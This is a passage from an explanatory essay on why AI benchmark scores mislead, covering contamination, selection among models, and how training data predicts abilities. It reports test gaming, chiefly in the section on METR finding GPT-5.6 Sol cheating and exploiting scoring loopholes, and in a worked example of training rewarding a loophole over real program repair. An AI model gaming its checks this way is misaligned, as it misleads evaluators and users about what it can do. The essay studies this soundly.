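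The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The checks for one of them required an option called "edit_only", which the report did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning included the detail that this option was added in about version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the software in question. Success on a task like this is evidence of memory, because someone who had only read the report would probably have failed. The memory could be of Django rather than of the test, since a programmer who knew Django well might also have remembered the option.

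OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce either the official fix or the exact wording of the report for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number, which is strong evidence that the task was in its training data. The published examples for the other two models are less convincing. GPT-5.2 had received a hint that gave away most of the fix, and Claude quoted lines that the official fix deletes, which a model taking the test can read in the code.

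OpenAI also says that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score. The audit is therefore good evidence that the test is contaminated, but it can't be used to correct a score of 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI has since audited that test and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

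### Models that have seen the answers and don't need them

Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show that a model is unable to solve it. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had a GSM8K score that exaggerated its ability. It scored about six points lower on the new problems in GSM1k, but it still solved just over half of them. Zhang and colleagues note that this was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times larger.

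A simple calculation shows why contamination can matter a lot for one model and hardly at all for another. Suppose that a model solves a share $a$ of new problems and has stored the answers to a share $m$ of the old ones, chosen without regard to difficulty. Its score on the old test will be

$$m + (1-m)a$$

which is higher than its score on new problems by $m(1-a)$. If it has stored half of the answers and can solve 40% of new problems, the leak adds 30 points. If it can solve 98% of new problems, the same leak adds only one point, since the model would have got nearly all of the stored problems right anyway.

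A small gap between the old and new scores therefore shows only that any leak made little difference to a strong model's score, not that the model never saw the test. Mistral Large was the only model in the Mistral family that did as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for its largest model alone. They find it more plausible that all the company's models had seen the test and the largest had also learned to solve such problems.

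### What outsiders can check

Whether a model has seen a question and whether it can answer similar ones are separate matters, and different checks are suited to each.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to complete part of a question | It has seen the question | Whether it can solve a new one |
| Measure how probable it finds the test's wording | It has probably seen the test or something very similar | Whether that affected its score |
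| Change the numbers in a question | Whether a stored answer explains its success | Whether it can solve other kinds of problem |
| Write new questions of the same difficulty | How well it does without stored answers | Whether it saw the old questions |

The first two checks can miss contamination. A model may have learned from a translation or paraphrase of a question without being able to recite the original, and developers may train it not to recite text at all. The checks can also wrongly indicate contamination if the wording is easy to guess. Qwen and Llama each completed 5% of the problems in LiveMathBench exactly when given the first 80% of each one, although the problems were new. Researchers should therefore compare a model's result with its result on questions it can't have seen. Measuring the probability of a text also requires the model's token probabilities, which the developers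 of commercial models often don't provide.

Test results are harder to interpret when information is removed from a question than when its numbers are changed. *DMCD* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to propose which quantities in a dataset affect which others, based on their names and descriptions. Its developers asked the model to complete sentences from papers about the test datasets and to identify the papers from lists of variables. They also tested the system with less descriptive information, and found no evidence that it relied on memorised answers. But a model that does worse without names and descriptions may have lost either information it used to reason or a cue it used to recall the answer.

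New questions give the most direct evidence of ability, and outsiders can write them without knowing anything about the training data. The strength of the evidence depends on how closely the new questions match the old ones in difficulty, which is why Zhang and colleagues worked so hard to match them. A program can generate as many arithmetic questions as a tester needs, but experts have to write new competition mathematics problems or software repair tasks, which is slow and expensive.

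Some test makers put a distinctive string of characters, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of the training data. This works only if developers look for the string and people who copy the questions to other websites copy the string too. For the few models with public training data, such as OLMo, outsiders can search the data for the questions and can sometimes trace an answer to particular documents. For other models, they have to rely on what the developer says or on tests the developer hasn't seen. Running a private test on a commercial model makes the test less private, because the questions pass through the developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that developers would train on GSM1k after receiving it this way, but kept some problems back in case any did.

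## Models chosen for their scores: lucky winners and exploited scoring

A test that nobody has leaked can still mislead if a developer uses it to choose among many models. Suppose that 1,024 models each answer ten yes-or-no questions by guessing at random. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them gets a perfect score. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right)^{1024} \approx 0.63$$

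If the developer then discards every model that made a mistake, the survivor has a selection history. The developer kept it because it answered correctly, much as guess-and-check keeps networks that fit the training examples. But the surviving model is still guessing, and it will get about half of the next ten questions wrong.

### More questions or more candidates

Now suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 has the ability and always answers correctly, while the others guess. If a candidate gets all of $n$ questions right, the probability that it has the ability is

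$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 2^{-n}}$$

This is about 0.03 after five questions, 0.51 after ten and 0.999 after twenty. The developer keeps only perfect scorers each time, so the improvement comes entirely from the length of the test.

The number of candidates doesn't affect these figures. A model that answers all ten questions correctly has the ability with probability 0.51, whether the developer tested one model or a million. This holds only because the example specifies what share of candidates have the ability, which a developer seldom knows.

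Suppose instead that a new training method is equally likely to give the ability to half of the models or to none. If a developer trains one model and it gets all ten questions right, the probability that it has the ability is about 99.7%. If the developer trains 10,000 models and announces only that the best one got a perfect score, the probability that this model has the ability is about 50%, because at least one model would almost certainly get a perfect score by luck even if the method didn't work. The developer could settle the matter by reporting the number of perfect scores, which would be about 10 if the method doesn't work and about 5,000 if it does.

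### The best of several noisy scores

Most comparisons involve percentages rather than perfect scores, but luck affects them in the same way. Suppose that $n$ models are equally good, with a true accuracy of $\mu$, and that chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of $s$. The highest score will on average be

$$\mu + m_n s$$

where $m_n$ is about 1.54 for ten models and 2.51 for a hundred, if the scores follow a normal distribution. With a true accuracy of 80% and a test of 500 questions, $s$ is 1.8 percentage points. The best of ten models then scores 82.8% on average and the best of a hundred 84.5%. On new questions, each winner would average 80%. A test of 5,000 questions would reduce the bias for ten models from 2.8 points to 0.9.

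Selection works better when the models differ in true accuracy. The table shows the average result when a developer picks the highest scorer of ten models on the 500-question test and the models' true accuracies vary around 80%.

| Standard deviation of the true accuracies | Winner's score | Winner's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 points | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| 3 points | 85.4% | 84.0% |

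The winner's score is too high in every row. In the second row, its lead over the average model is nearly all luck, but in the last row about three-quarters of the lead is real, and the developer has found a better model. The winning scores in the first two rows are almost the same, so a developer can't tell from the winning score alone whether the models differ at all.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) raised this problem about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people to vote between pairs of answers. According to the paper, the site let a few large developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish a score only for a version that did well, which biased the ranking in their favour. The site's operators replied that models differ in quality, so a developer who tests several versions and releases the one people prefer is choosing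 a better model and not just a luckier one.

Both effects can happen. The critics' point matters most when the versions are nearly identical, as in the first two rows of the table, and the operators' point matters most when the versions differ a lot, as in the last row. Even then, the winning score is too high if it includes the votes that led the developer to choose that version. Votes cast afterwards don't have this bias, because they played no part in the choice. A ranking based only on those later votes would credit the chosen version for being better but not for its earlier luck.

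### Choosing which tests to report

A developer with only one model can also benefit from selection, by reporting the tests on which the model happens to do well. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models by their average score on every possible selection of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Across the 70 selections, six different models came top, and there were almost 60 different rankings of the top three. These models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any group of models with similar averages and different strengths.

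Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs of this kind of selection in newer models. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by assuming that model $m$ scores

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year.

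If developers tune their models to particular benchmarks, or report only their good results, models should look more capable on the benchmarks they report. Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score with ten on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. That is about eleven weeks of progress at the rate they had estimated, and on a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 1$ it would raise a score of 50% to 53%.

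The difference could be due to chance, since the researchers often got differences as large when they split the benchmarks into groups at random (p-values from 0.1 to 0.37). But with so few benchmarks, the check could easily miss a modest effect. The researchers also avoided collecting results for systems that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, which are the most likely to show a large effect. When a model had several results under different test settings, they used the highest, which introduces some upward bias into their own data. The check is fair evidence against very large distortions across the models they studied, but a particular model's score on a particular benchmark could still be much too high.

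### Choosing a model by signs of ability

The model that scores best on a developer's test may be the wrong one to choose, even if its score isn't due to luck. Developers usually choose between models by their scores on validation data, which they hold back from training for this purpose. Even an accurate validation score may be irrelevant if the model will be used on different data. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, using small networks for biology and chemistry. They trained 48 networks with different settings for each comparison.

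On tasks about molecular properties, the networks that did best on validation data also tended to do best on the data they were meant for, with rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.77. On two protein tasks, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.10, so the validation ranking was useless. In one of these tasks, every protein in the final test was fitter than the fittest protein in the training data. More validation data of the same kind would not have helped for that task, since it could not show how a network would do with fitter proteins.

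A developer could also look inside the networks. Nagarsekar and colleagues measured how strongly a network's units respond to the training examples. On the molecular tasks, networks with weaker responses tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, which is their error on new data minus their error on the training data. But this didn't reliably identify the best network, since a network can have a smaller gap and still do worse on new data. For example, a network with a training error of 0.6 and a gap of 0.1 has an error of 0.7 on new data, while one with a training error of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3 has an error of only 0.5.

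The measure seemed to work very well on the other protein task, where choosing by it gave a lower error than choosing by validation data in all 20 repetitions. But most of the chosen networks had collapsed. In a typical one, 99.8% of the units never responded to anything, and the network predicted almost the same value for every protein, so it couldn't distinguish a good protein from a bad one. The new proteins were so different from the old ones that always predicting the average of the training data gave a lower error than trying to tell them apart. The developer would have chosen these networks for their low internal activity, and their low error would have seemed to confirm the choice.

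These were small networks trained on biological data, so the correlations may not carry over to language models. The collapsed networks are still a clear and repeated case of spurious success. Their error would have stayed just as low on more proteins of the same kind, but looking at the individual predictions was enough to reveal the problem.

### Does selection explain success?

Philosophers of science have long argued about what selection can explain. Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least approximately true. Many defend this view with the no-miracles argument, according to which the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that the success of current theories is no more surprising than mice running from cats. Mice that didn't run died out, and scientists dropped the theories that failed.

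Jarrett Leplin objected that this answers a different question. Wimbledon's strict qualifying rounds explain why the finalists are great players, because nobody else could have reached the final, but not why these particular people play so well. Explaining that would require mentioning their speed or technique, which also got them through the qualifying rounds. Similarly, a developer's choices can explain why the company has a model that passes its test without explaining why that model passes.

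*The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends van Fraassen by arguing that the second question may not need an answer. In its example, a customer types a secret three-digit number into a computer and receives the correct number from Clara, a supposed psychic. The customer then learns that 100,000 people had guessed and that the computer picked Clara at random from those who were right. About 100 of the 100,000 would have been right by luck. When the company insists that this doesn't explain how Clara knew the number, the customer can reasonably answer that she probably didn't know it and was just lucky.

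This is a good answer about Clara and would be a good one about the model that guessed ten questions correctly. But as the paper notes, Clara's lucky guess gives no reason to expect another, whereas we expect our best theories to keep succeeding. People who use a model also expect it to keep succeeding. If Clara guessed a second number correctly after the computer had picked her, luck would be a poor explanation, since the chance of a lucky guess would have been only 1 in 1,000.

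A long record from before the choice is less impressive. In the paper's example, the company could have eliminated guessers in three rounds, one for each digit. Clara would then have succeeded three times in a row, but would have been no less lucky.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, apply the no-miracles argument to AlphaFold2, which predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes from their amino acid sequences. In a competition, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. They argue that the best explanation of this success is that AlphaFold2 accurately represents the features of proteins relevant to its task. They claim only that this argument is as good as the no-miracles argument for scientific theories, not that either is sound.

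They explicitly reject training history as an answer. History may explain how AlphaFold2 became successful, but they want to know why it succeeds in its present state. They say AlphaFold2 would do just as well if it had appeared fully formed on its developer's computers, with no history. A behavioural account implies the same about the file of random bits.

A defender of the historical account can fairly object that training a model differs from choosing one of many finished models. The computer that picked Clara had no effect on her guess, whereas gradient descent changes the network, and each change builds on earlier ones. The history of those changes explains why AlphaFold2 has its weights. But the weights explain why its predictions are right, and they would explain this equally well if they had come from somewhere else.

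The no-miracles argument also depends on how common success is. Rowbottom and colleagues give an example in which a true theory has a 90% chance of success and a false one has a 10% chance. If 30% of theories in the field succeed, then 25% of all theories in the field must be true, and a successful theory has a 75% chance of being true. They propose the same reasoning for AI systems, with accurate representation in place of truth.

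The share of AI systems that succeed is hard to find out because developers don't usually publish the models they discard. Suppose 30% of published systems succeed, but only 12% of all trained systems do. On the same assumptions, only 2.5% of all trained systems represent their subject accurately, and the probability that a successful system does so falls from 75% to about 19%. The other assumption, that inaccurate systems rarely succeed, is false for some tests. Even the BERT models that ignored who did what to whom did well on the ordinary inference test. Rowbottom and colleagues partly guard against inaccurate systems succeeding by considering only systems that have made many successful new predictions.

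A follow-up paper, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), defends a weaker conclusion, that a system's successful predictions support the existence of "quasi-representations", states that would count as representations if they were about something. This avoids the dispute over whether a model's states can be about the world. The paper applies the argument to GraphCast, a weather forecasting system. Why the system succeeds is still a question about what is inside it now.

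### Eleven hours or 270

The wrong model can win by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, as well as through luck or unsuitable data. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that while trying to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people about four hours, its time horizon is four hours. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time people need for the task, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In some attempts, the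 model broke the rules or exploited loopholes instead of doing the task as intended.

The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts. R&D World gives all three results.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

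The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. It is far longer than any of the tasks, so it extends a trend well beyond the evidence, and METR doesn't consider its test reliable in that range. The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR said that it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had used sensitive information from the company.

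Each way of treating the cheating attempts measures something slightly different. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets the scoring program to record a pass. That may be worth knowing, since finding loopholes is an ability and can be a dangerous one, but it is separate from the ability to do the programming tasks.

Counting attempts that exploit the scoring as failures measures how often the model does the tasks in the permitted way. This rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because a model that cheats on half of its tasks is not much use, however capable it is. But the rule may underestimate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

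Harding and Sharadin's procedure would discard the attempts, since the model's output was directed at something other than the task. Here, that produces the least certain estimate, because it removes much of the evidence from some of the longest tasks, which were also among the most informative. It can also bias the result if the model tends to cheat on tasks it would otherwise fail, because the remaining tasks are then mostly ones it finds easier. A 71-hour time horizon on those tasks might not hold for the ones METR had to leave out.

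All three estimates also depend on METR detecting the cheating. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which should have helped. But any cheating METR missed would count as success in all three, so even the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, could be too high.

### When training rewards a loophole

METR's measurement doesn't show how Sol acquired this tendency, but reinforcement learning could produce one like it. Suppose a developer trains a model to repair programs and rewards every attempt that passes an automatic check. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and attempts that exploit a loophole in the check pass 90% of the time. At first, the model tries the loophole in only 5% of its attempts.

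As a simplification, suppose that each round of training scales the model's use of each method in proportion to how often that method earns a reward. The odds of using the loophole then triple every round.

| | Attempts using the loophole | Attempts that pass the check | Attempts that repair the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 33% | 28.5% |
| After four rounds | 81% | 78.6% | 5.7% |

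The model's score more than doubles while the share of programs it repairs falls by four-fifths. Every change in its behaviour came from rewarding what the developer measured as success. Someone who knew only that the developer had trained the model to repair programs, and that its rewards had risen steadily, would have good historical evidence for the false conclusion that it had become better at repairing them.

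Choosing between finished models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one model repairs 60% of programs and never cheats. Another repairs 40% and uses a loophole to pass the check on half of the rest, so it passes on 70% in total. On a test of 20 programs, the cheating model would score higher about three times in four (counting a tie as half). On a test of 1,000 programs, it would almost always score higher. A longer test protects the developer against lucky guessers, but in this case it makes the developer more likely to choose the worse programmer.

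A defender of the historical account can reply that these examples describe the history too loosely. The developer wanted repaired programs, but training rewarded, and so selected for, passing the check. On the historical account, then, the model has the ability to pass the check, not the ability to repair programs. This seems right about the loophole, and it explains the model's behaviour better than the score does.

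The reply needs more detail to deal with the honest repairs. They too earned rewards only by passing the check, so at this level of description they have the same selected function as the loophole. The defender could distinguish the two by why they passed, which also mattered for the balls in Sober's toy. An honest repair passed because it made the program work, and would have failed otherwise, while the loophole passed whether or not the program worked.

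Finding this out requires a record of the attempts as well as the rewards. Developers can keep this record and read samples of it, or have another model search it. History is more useful here than it was with the hundred BERT models, because a developer who reads the rewarded attempts may notice the loophole before any test reveals it, and can then correct the check and retrain the model.

The defender could also say that using the loophole is a malfunction, even though training rewarded it, because the developer didn't intend it. But the developer's intention was the same before and after the model started to cheat, so it can't show which method the model uses.

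Even a complete record of the rewarded attempts doesn't show what the model can do. In the example, honest repairs work 30% of the time both before and after training, but the trained model seldom attempts them. Real training could also improve the model's honest repairs while making them rarer, or let the skill decline through lack of use. A tester can measure the skill by closing the loophole and giving the model new programs to repair. If it still tries the old loophole, the tester can ask for an honest repair in a different way or train it slightly further. If the model then repairs 30% of the programs, it has that level of ability, even though most of its rewards came from cheating.

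## Ciphers and filtered biology texts: predicting abilities from training data

A developer who sees a model's rewards rise may be wrong about what it has learned, and BERT models trained on the same examples can differ in what they can do. Even so, some facts about training, such as how often a task appears in the training text and whether the developers removed a subject from that text, let researchers predict where a model will fail before they test it.

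### Predictions from next-word training

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 1 "cat" becomes "dbu". The reader moves every letter back, and the method is the same for all 25 shifts. People on online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12.

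In *Embers of Autoregression*, first released in 2023, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked what to expect of a system trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, a task known as autoregression. (McCoy also led the BERT studies.) They compare their approach to explanations in biology. For example, the mammalian body plan evolved for life on four legs, which helps explain why people, who walk on two, get lower back pain.

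"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, and better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal complexity. It predicted that the probability of the question's wording would matter less often, and would matter most when a model could only have learned the answer by reading it, as with a public figure's birthday.

The prediction about likely answers may seem odd, since a coded message has only one right answer, however unlikely that answer is. But a language model looks for text that is probable given its input, and by Bayes' rule

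$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second makes no difference. A network's estimates are rarely that exact, so it can choose a wrong answer because that answer is more common.

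For example, when GPT-4 decoded a rot-13 sentence about names that people "chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The rot-13 forms of these words, "punatrq" and "punagrq", differ by one letter. Suppose the model's decoding favours "chanted" by 3 to 1, but "changed" is 20 times as likely in a sentence like this. The combined odds are then 20 to 3 in favour of "changed". If the decoding favoured "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 50 to 1 in favour of "chanted".

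McCoy and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 11 tasks. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores, each based on 100 questions.

| Task | Easier version | Score | Harder version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | Answer is a scrambled sentence | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is a scrambled sentence | 53% |
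| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 83% | Answer is a scrambled sentence | 2% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Encode a message in rot-13 | Message is an ordinary sentence | 21% | Message is a scrambled sentence | 11% |

The three most common cipher shifts in a large collection of web text were 1, 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts, but less than 3% of those with any other shift. When it failed, it often wrote a famous quotation instead. For example, it decoded a shift-10 message about a university professor as "To be or not to be, that is the question".

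The pattern varied between models. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, although its accuracy still had a peak at 13. Gemini 1.0 failed on nearly every cipher. All the models did better on birthdays when the person's name was more probable as text, but on most other tasks the probability of the input made little difference, as the researchers had predicted.

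McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its cipher scores, but it still did better with common shifts and likely answers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy found that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters. GPT-4 could evidently do the shifting, so a tester who had given it only rare ciphers would have underestimated its ability.

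Testers can use these predictions to choose which changes to try in a perturbation test. Someone who thinks of a cipher as a simple procedure has no reason to compare a shift of 13 with a shift of 12 unless they know what the model trained on. A file of random bits that happened to match GPT-4's weights would show the same peak at 13, but nobody could have predicted it from the file's history.

### Newer models and rarer tasks

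In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), the same researchers tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which learned by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

The effect of rare tasks was harder to find. On the original questions, o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions, but its scores were so high that a difference might not have shown, so it was also tested on harder versions. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It was also better with a shift of 13 than with 12, except when the answer was a very likely sentence. Rare tasks could also take more effort even when accuracy was almost the same. o1 was right 100% of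 the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o on Caesar ciphers in December 2024. It decoded all 25 English texts with a shift of 3, but only 20 with a shift of 6 and 17 with a shift of 9. When encoding the texts, it got 16 right with a shift of 3 and none with a shift of 6 or 9. Musawi and Lu call this contamination, though it needn't mean that the model had seen the test. Its training data may have contained more examples with a shift of 3.

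They also suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some English words. The common shift gave no advantage with nonsense words, which fits this idea. GPT-4o decoded 7, 10 and 8 of the 25 nonsense texts with shifts of 3, 6 and 9, but these samples are too small to settle the matter. In another version of the test, GPT-4o first wrote out a table showing what each letter becomes. Its tables were correct, but with a shift of 6 it still got only 10% of the English texts right.

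The evidence about ciphers is thinner for models from 2026. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) gave several chatbots one rot-13 sentence in April. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google decoded it. A safety filter stopped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from replying, so the test doesn't show whether it could. Next-word training should make an ordinary sentence in the most common cipher the easiest case, so these successes don't show how the models would do with scrambled sentences or rare shifts.

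Programming provides better evidence about recent models. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. The models also had to solve the problems in five esoteric languages, which people invent as curiosities and rarely use. In one, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, even with the full documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

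Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap largely to lack of training text. On GitHub, where programmers share code, they counted 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 86 labelled Befunge-98. But if rarity were the whole explanation, models should have done better in Brainfuck than in Befunge-98, and their best scores were 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98. The inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of awkwardness from that of rarity. The ciphers are a cleaner test of the effect of training text because a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, although the models in those tests are now old.

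### Tracing answers to training documents

How common a task is in the training text helps predict a model's average performance on it. To trace a particular answer to its sources, researchers can estimate each document's influence, which is how much the answer would have changed if the document had counted for slightly more or less in training. They can't retrain a large model once for every document, so they approximate the influence.

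Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $L(z,\theta)$ its loss on document $z$, and $f(\theta)$ the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. The influence of $z$ is approximately

$$-\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\nabla$ gives the rate at which each quantity changes as the weights change. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would move if the document counted for more. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

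The calculation is easy for a model that has one weight $w$ and always outputs $w$. Suppose it trains on the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10, with the average squared error as its loss. It settles on their average, 5. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is $2(5-10) = -10$ and the curvature is 2, so the influence of the 10 is $10/2 = 5$ per unit of extra weight. Each number has a weight of one quarter, so removing the 10 would lower the output by an estimated 1.25. The true drop is 1.67, since the average of the other three is 3.33. With a thousand training numbers, the estimate would be wrong by 0.1%.

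The formula is much harder to apply to language models. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to simplify it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which may not be true of a large model.

Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much a sample of pre-training documents influenced two language models of different sizes when they answered factual questions and simple mathematical problems. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents, and the most influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematical problems of the same type, the same documents tended to be influential. These documents usually didn't contain the answers, but many showed how to solve such problems, for instance with a formula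 or code.

This is evidence that the models had learned methods for these problems, since a model repeating stored answers should have depended on documents containing those answers. But the researchers looked at only a sample of the documents, so the answer to a problem could have been in one they didn't examine. Influence can also be spread across too many documents to detect. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from those pages. And a model that learned from worked solutions may have learned a method that works only on some problems, so a tester would have to check it on new ones.

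Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse the influence a document would have on average, if developers shuffled the data and trained again, with the influence it had on a particular model in the actual training run. The two can differ because documents that come later in training have more influence. To find out whether a particular model is reciting an answer, researchers need to look at influence in the actual run.

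### Removing a subject from the training text

Influence estimates are made after a model is trained. Developers can also change the training text in advance and see what the model fails to learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the pre-training data and trained language models from scratch on the rest. These models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology than a model trained on the unfiltered data, but about as well on unrelated tests.

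The filter helps an evaluator interpret a failed test. A model may fail because it lacks the knowledge, refuses to answer, or was given an unsuitable prompt. Suppose models with the knowledge fail the test 30% of the time and models without it fail 95% of the time. If the evaluator thought before the test that the model had a 50% chance of having the knowledge, a failure raises the probability that it lacks the knowledge to 76%.

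Now suppose the evaluator also knows that the developers used a filter, and that only 1 in 20 models trained with this filter has the knowledge. Before any test, the probability that the model lacks the knowledge is 95%, and a failed test raises this to 98%. Repeating the test might add little, because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again. The filter is a different kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the model refuses to answer. As with the BERT models, though, a figure like 1 in 20 has to come from tests.

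O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models by training them further on text about the missing subject. The models resisted this for much longer than models that had instead been given safety training after pre-training. By Harding and Sharadin's test of a little further training, safety training often hides knowledge that a model still has, whereas filtering stops it from acquiring much of that knowledge. A filtered model can still eventually learn the subject if it trains on enough text about it.

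The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, for example in search results. So a gap in the training text is good evidence that a model can't answer from memory, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't answer with a reference book. Whether this counts as having the ability depends on what the prompt leaves the model to do. A prompt that contains the answer, like the one that begins "The answer is 57", only requires copying. But if the model has to combine several passages to answer a question that none of them answers directly, it is using an ability to read and reason, which the filter didn't remove. The training data can't show whether users can connect the model to a search engine, so a regulator would have to consider that as well.

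A filter can also miss relevant documents, and a model may be able to work out some of the missing facts from related ones. Testing the filtered model is how to find out whether either has happened. If the model fails, the known gap in its training makes it less likely that it is merely refusing, and the failure makes it less likely that the filter missed relevant documents. The gap and the failed test are therefore stronger evidence together than either is alone that the model lacks the ability.

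### The order in which skills appear

Biderman and colleagues think researchers too often wait for a model to misbehave and then patch it, an attitude they call "fix it in post", after the film-makers' phrase. Their example is DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that mostly drew white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model's bias.

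They propose three increasingly difficult measures of progress towards a science of training: predicting a property of a model before training ends, changing course during training if something is going wrong, and designing a training process that reliably produces a desired property. Some work already goes beyond predicting the loss. One study they cite found that saved copies from partway through a training run are better predictors of what the final model will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are. Another found that the variety of sentence structures in the training data determined whether models learned grammatical rules or shortcuts.

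They add that successful prediction is not enough, because a curve fitted to past training runs may predict the next one without explaining anything. Someone who only needs to know whether a model has an ability might not need an explanation, but without one, nobody would know whether the curve still applied if the next run used a new kind of data.

Trott makes a similar case by comparing the study of models with the study of children. Psychologists learn things from how children develop that they couldn't learn from adults alone. He describes work by Chang and colleagues on small language models. Early in training, the models' predictions mostly reflected how common each word is. They then came to resemble predictions based on the previous word alone, and later on the previous two, three and four words.

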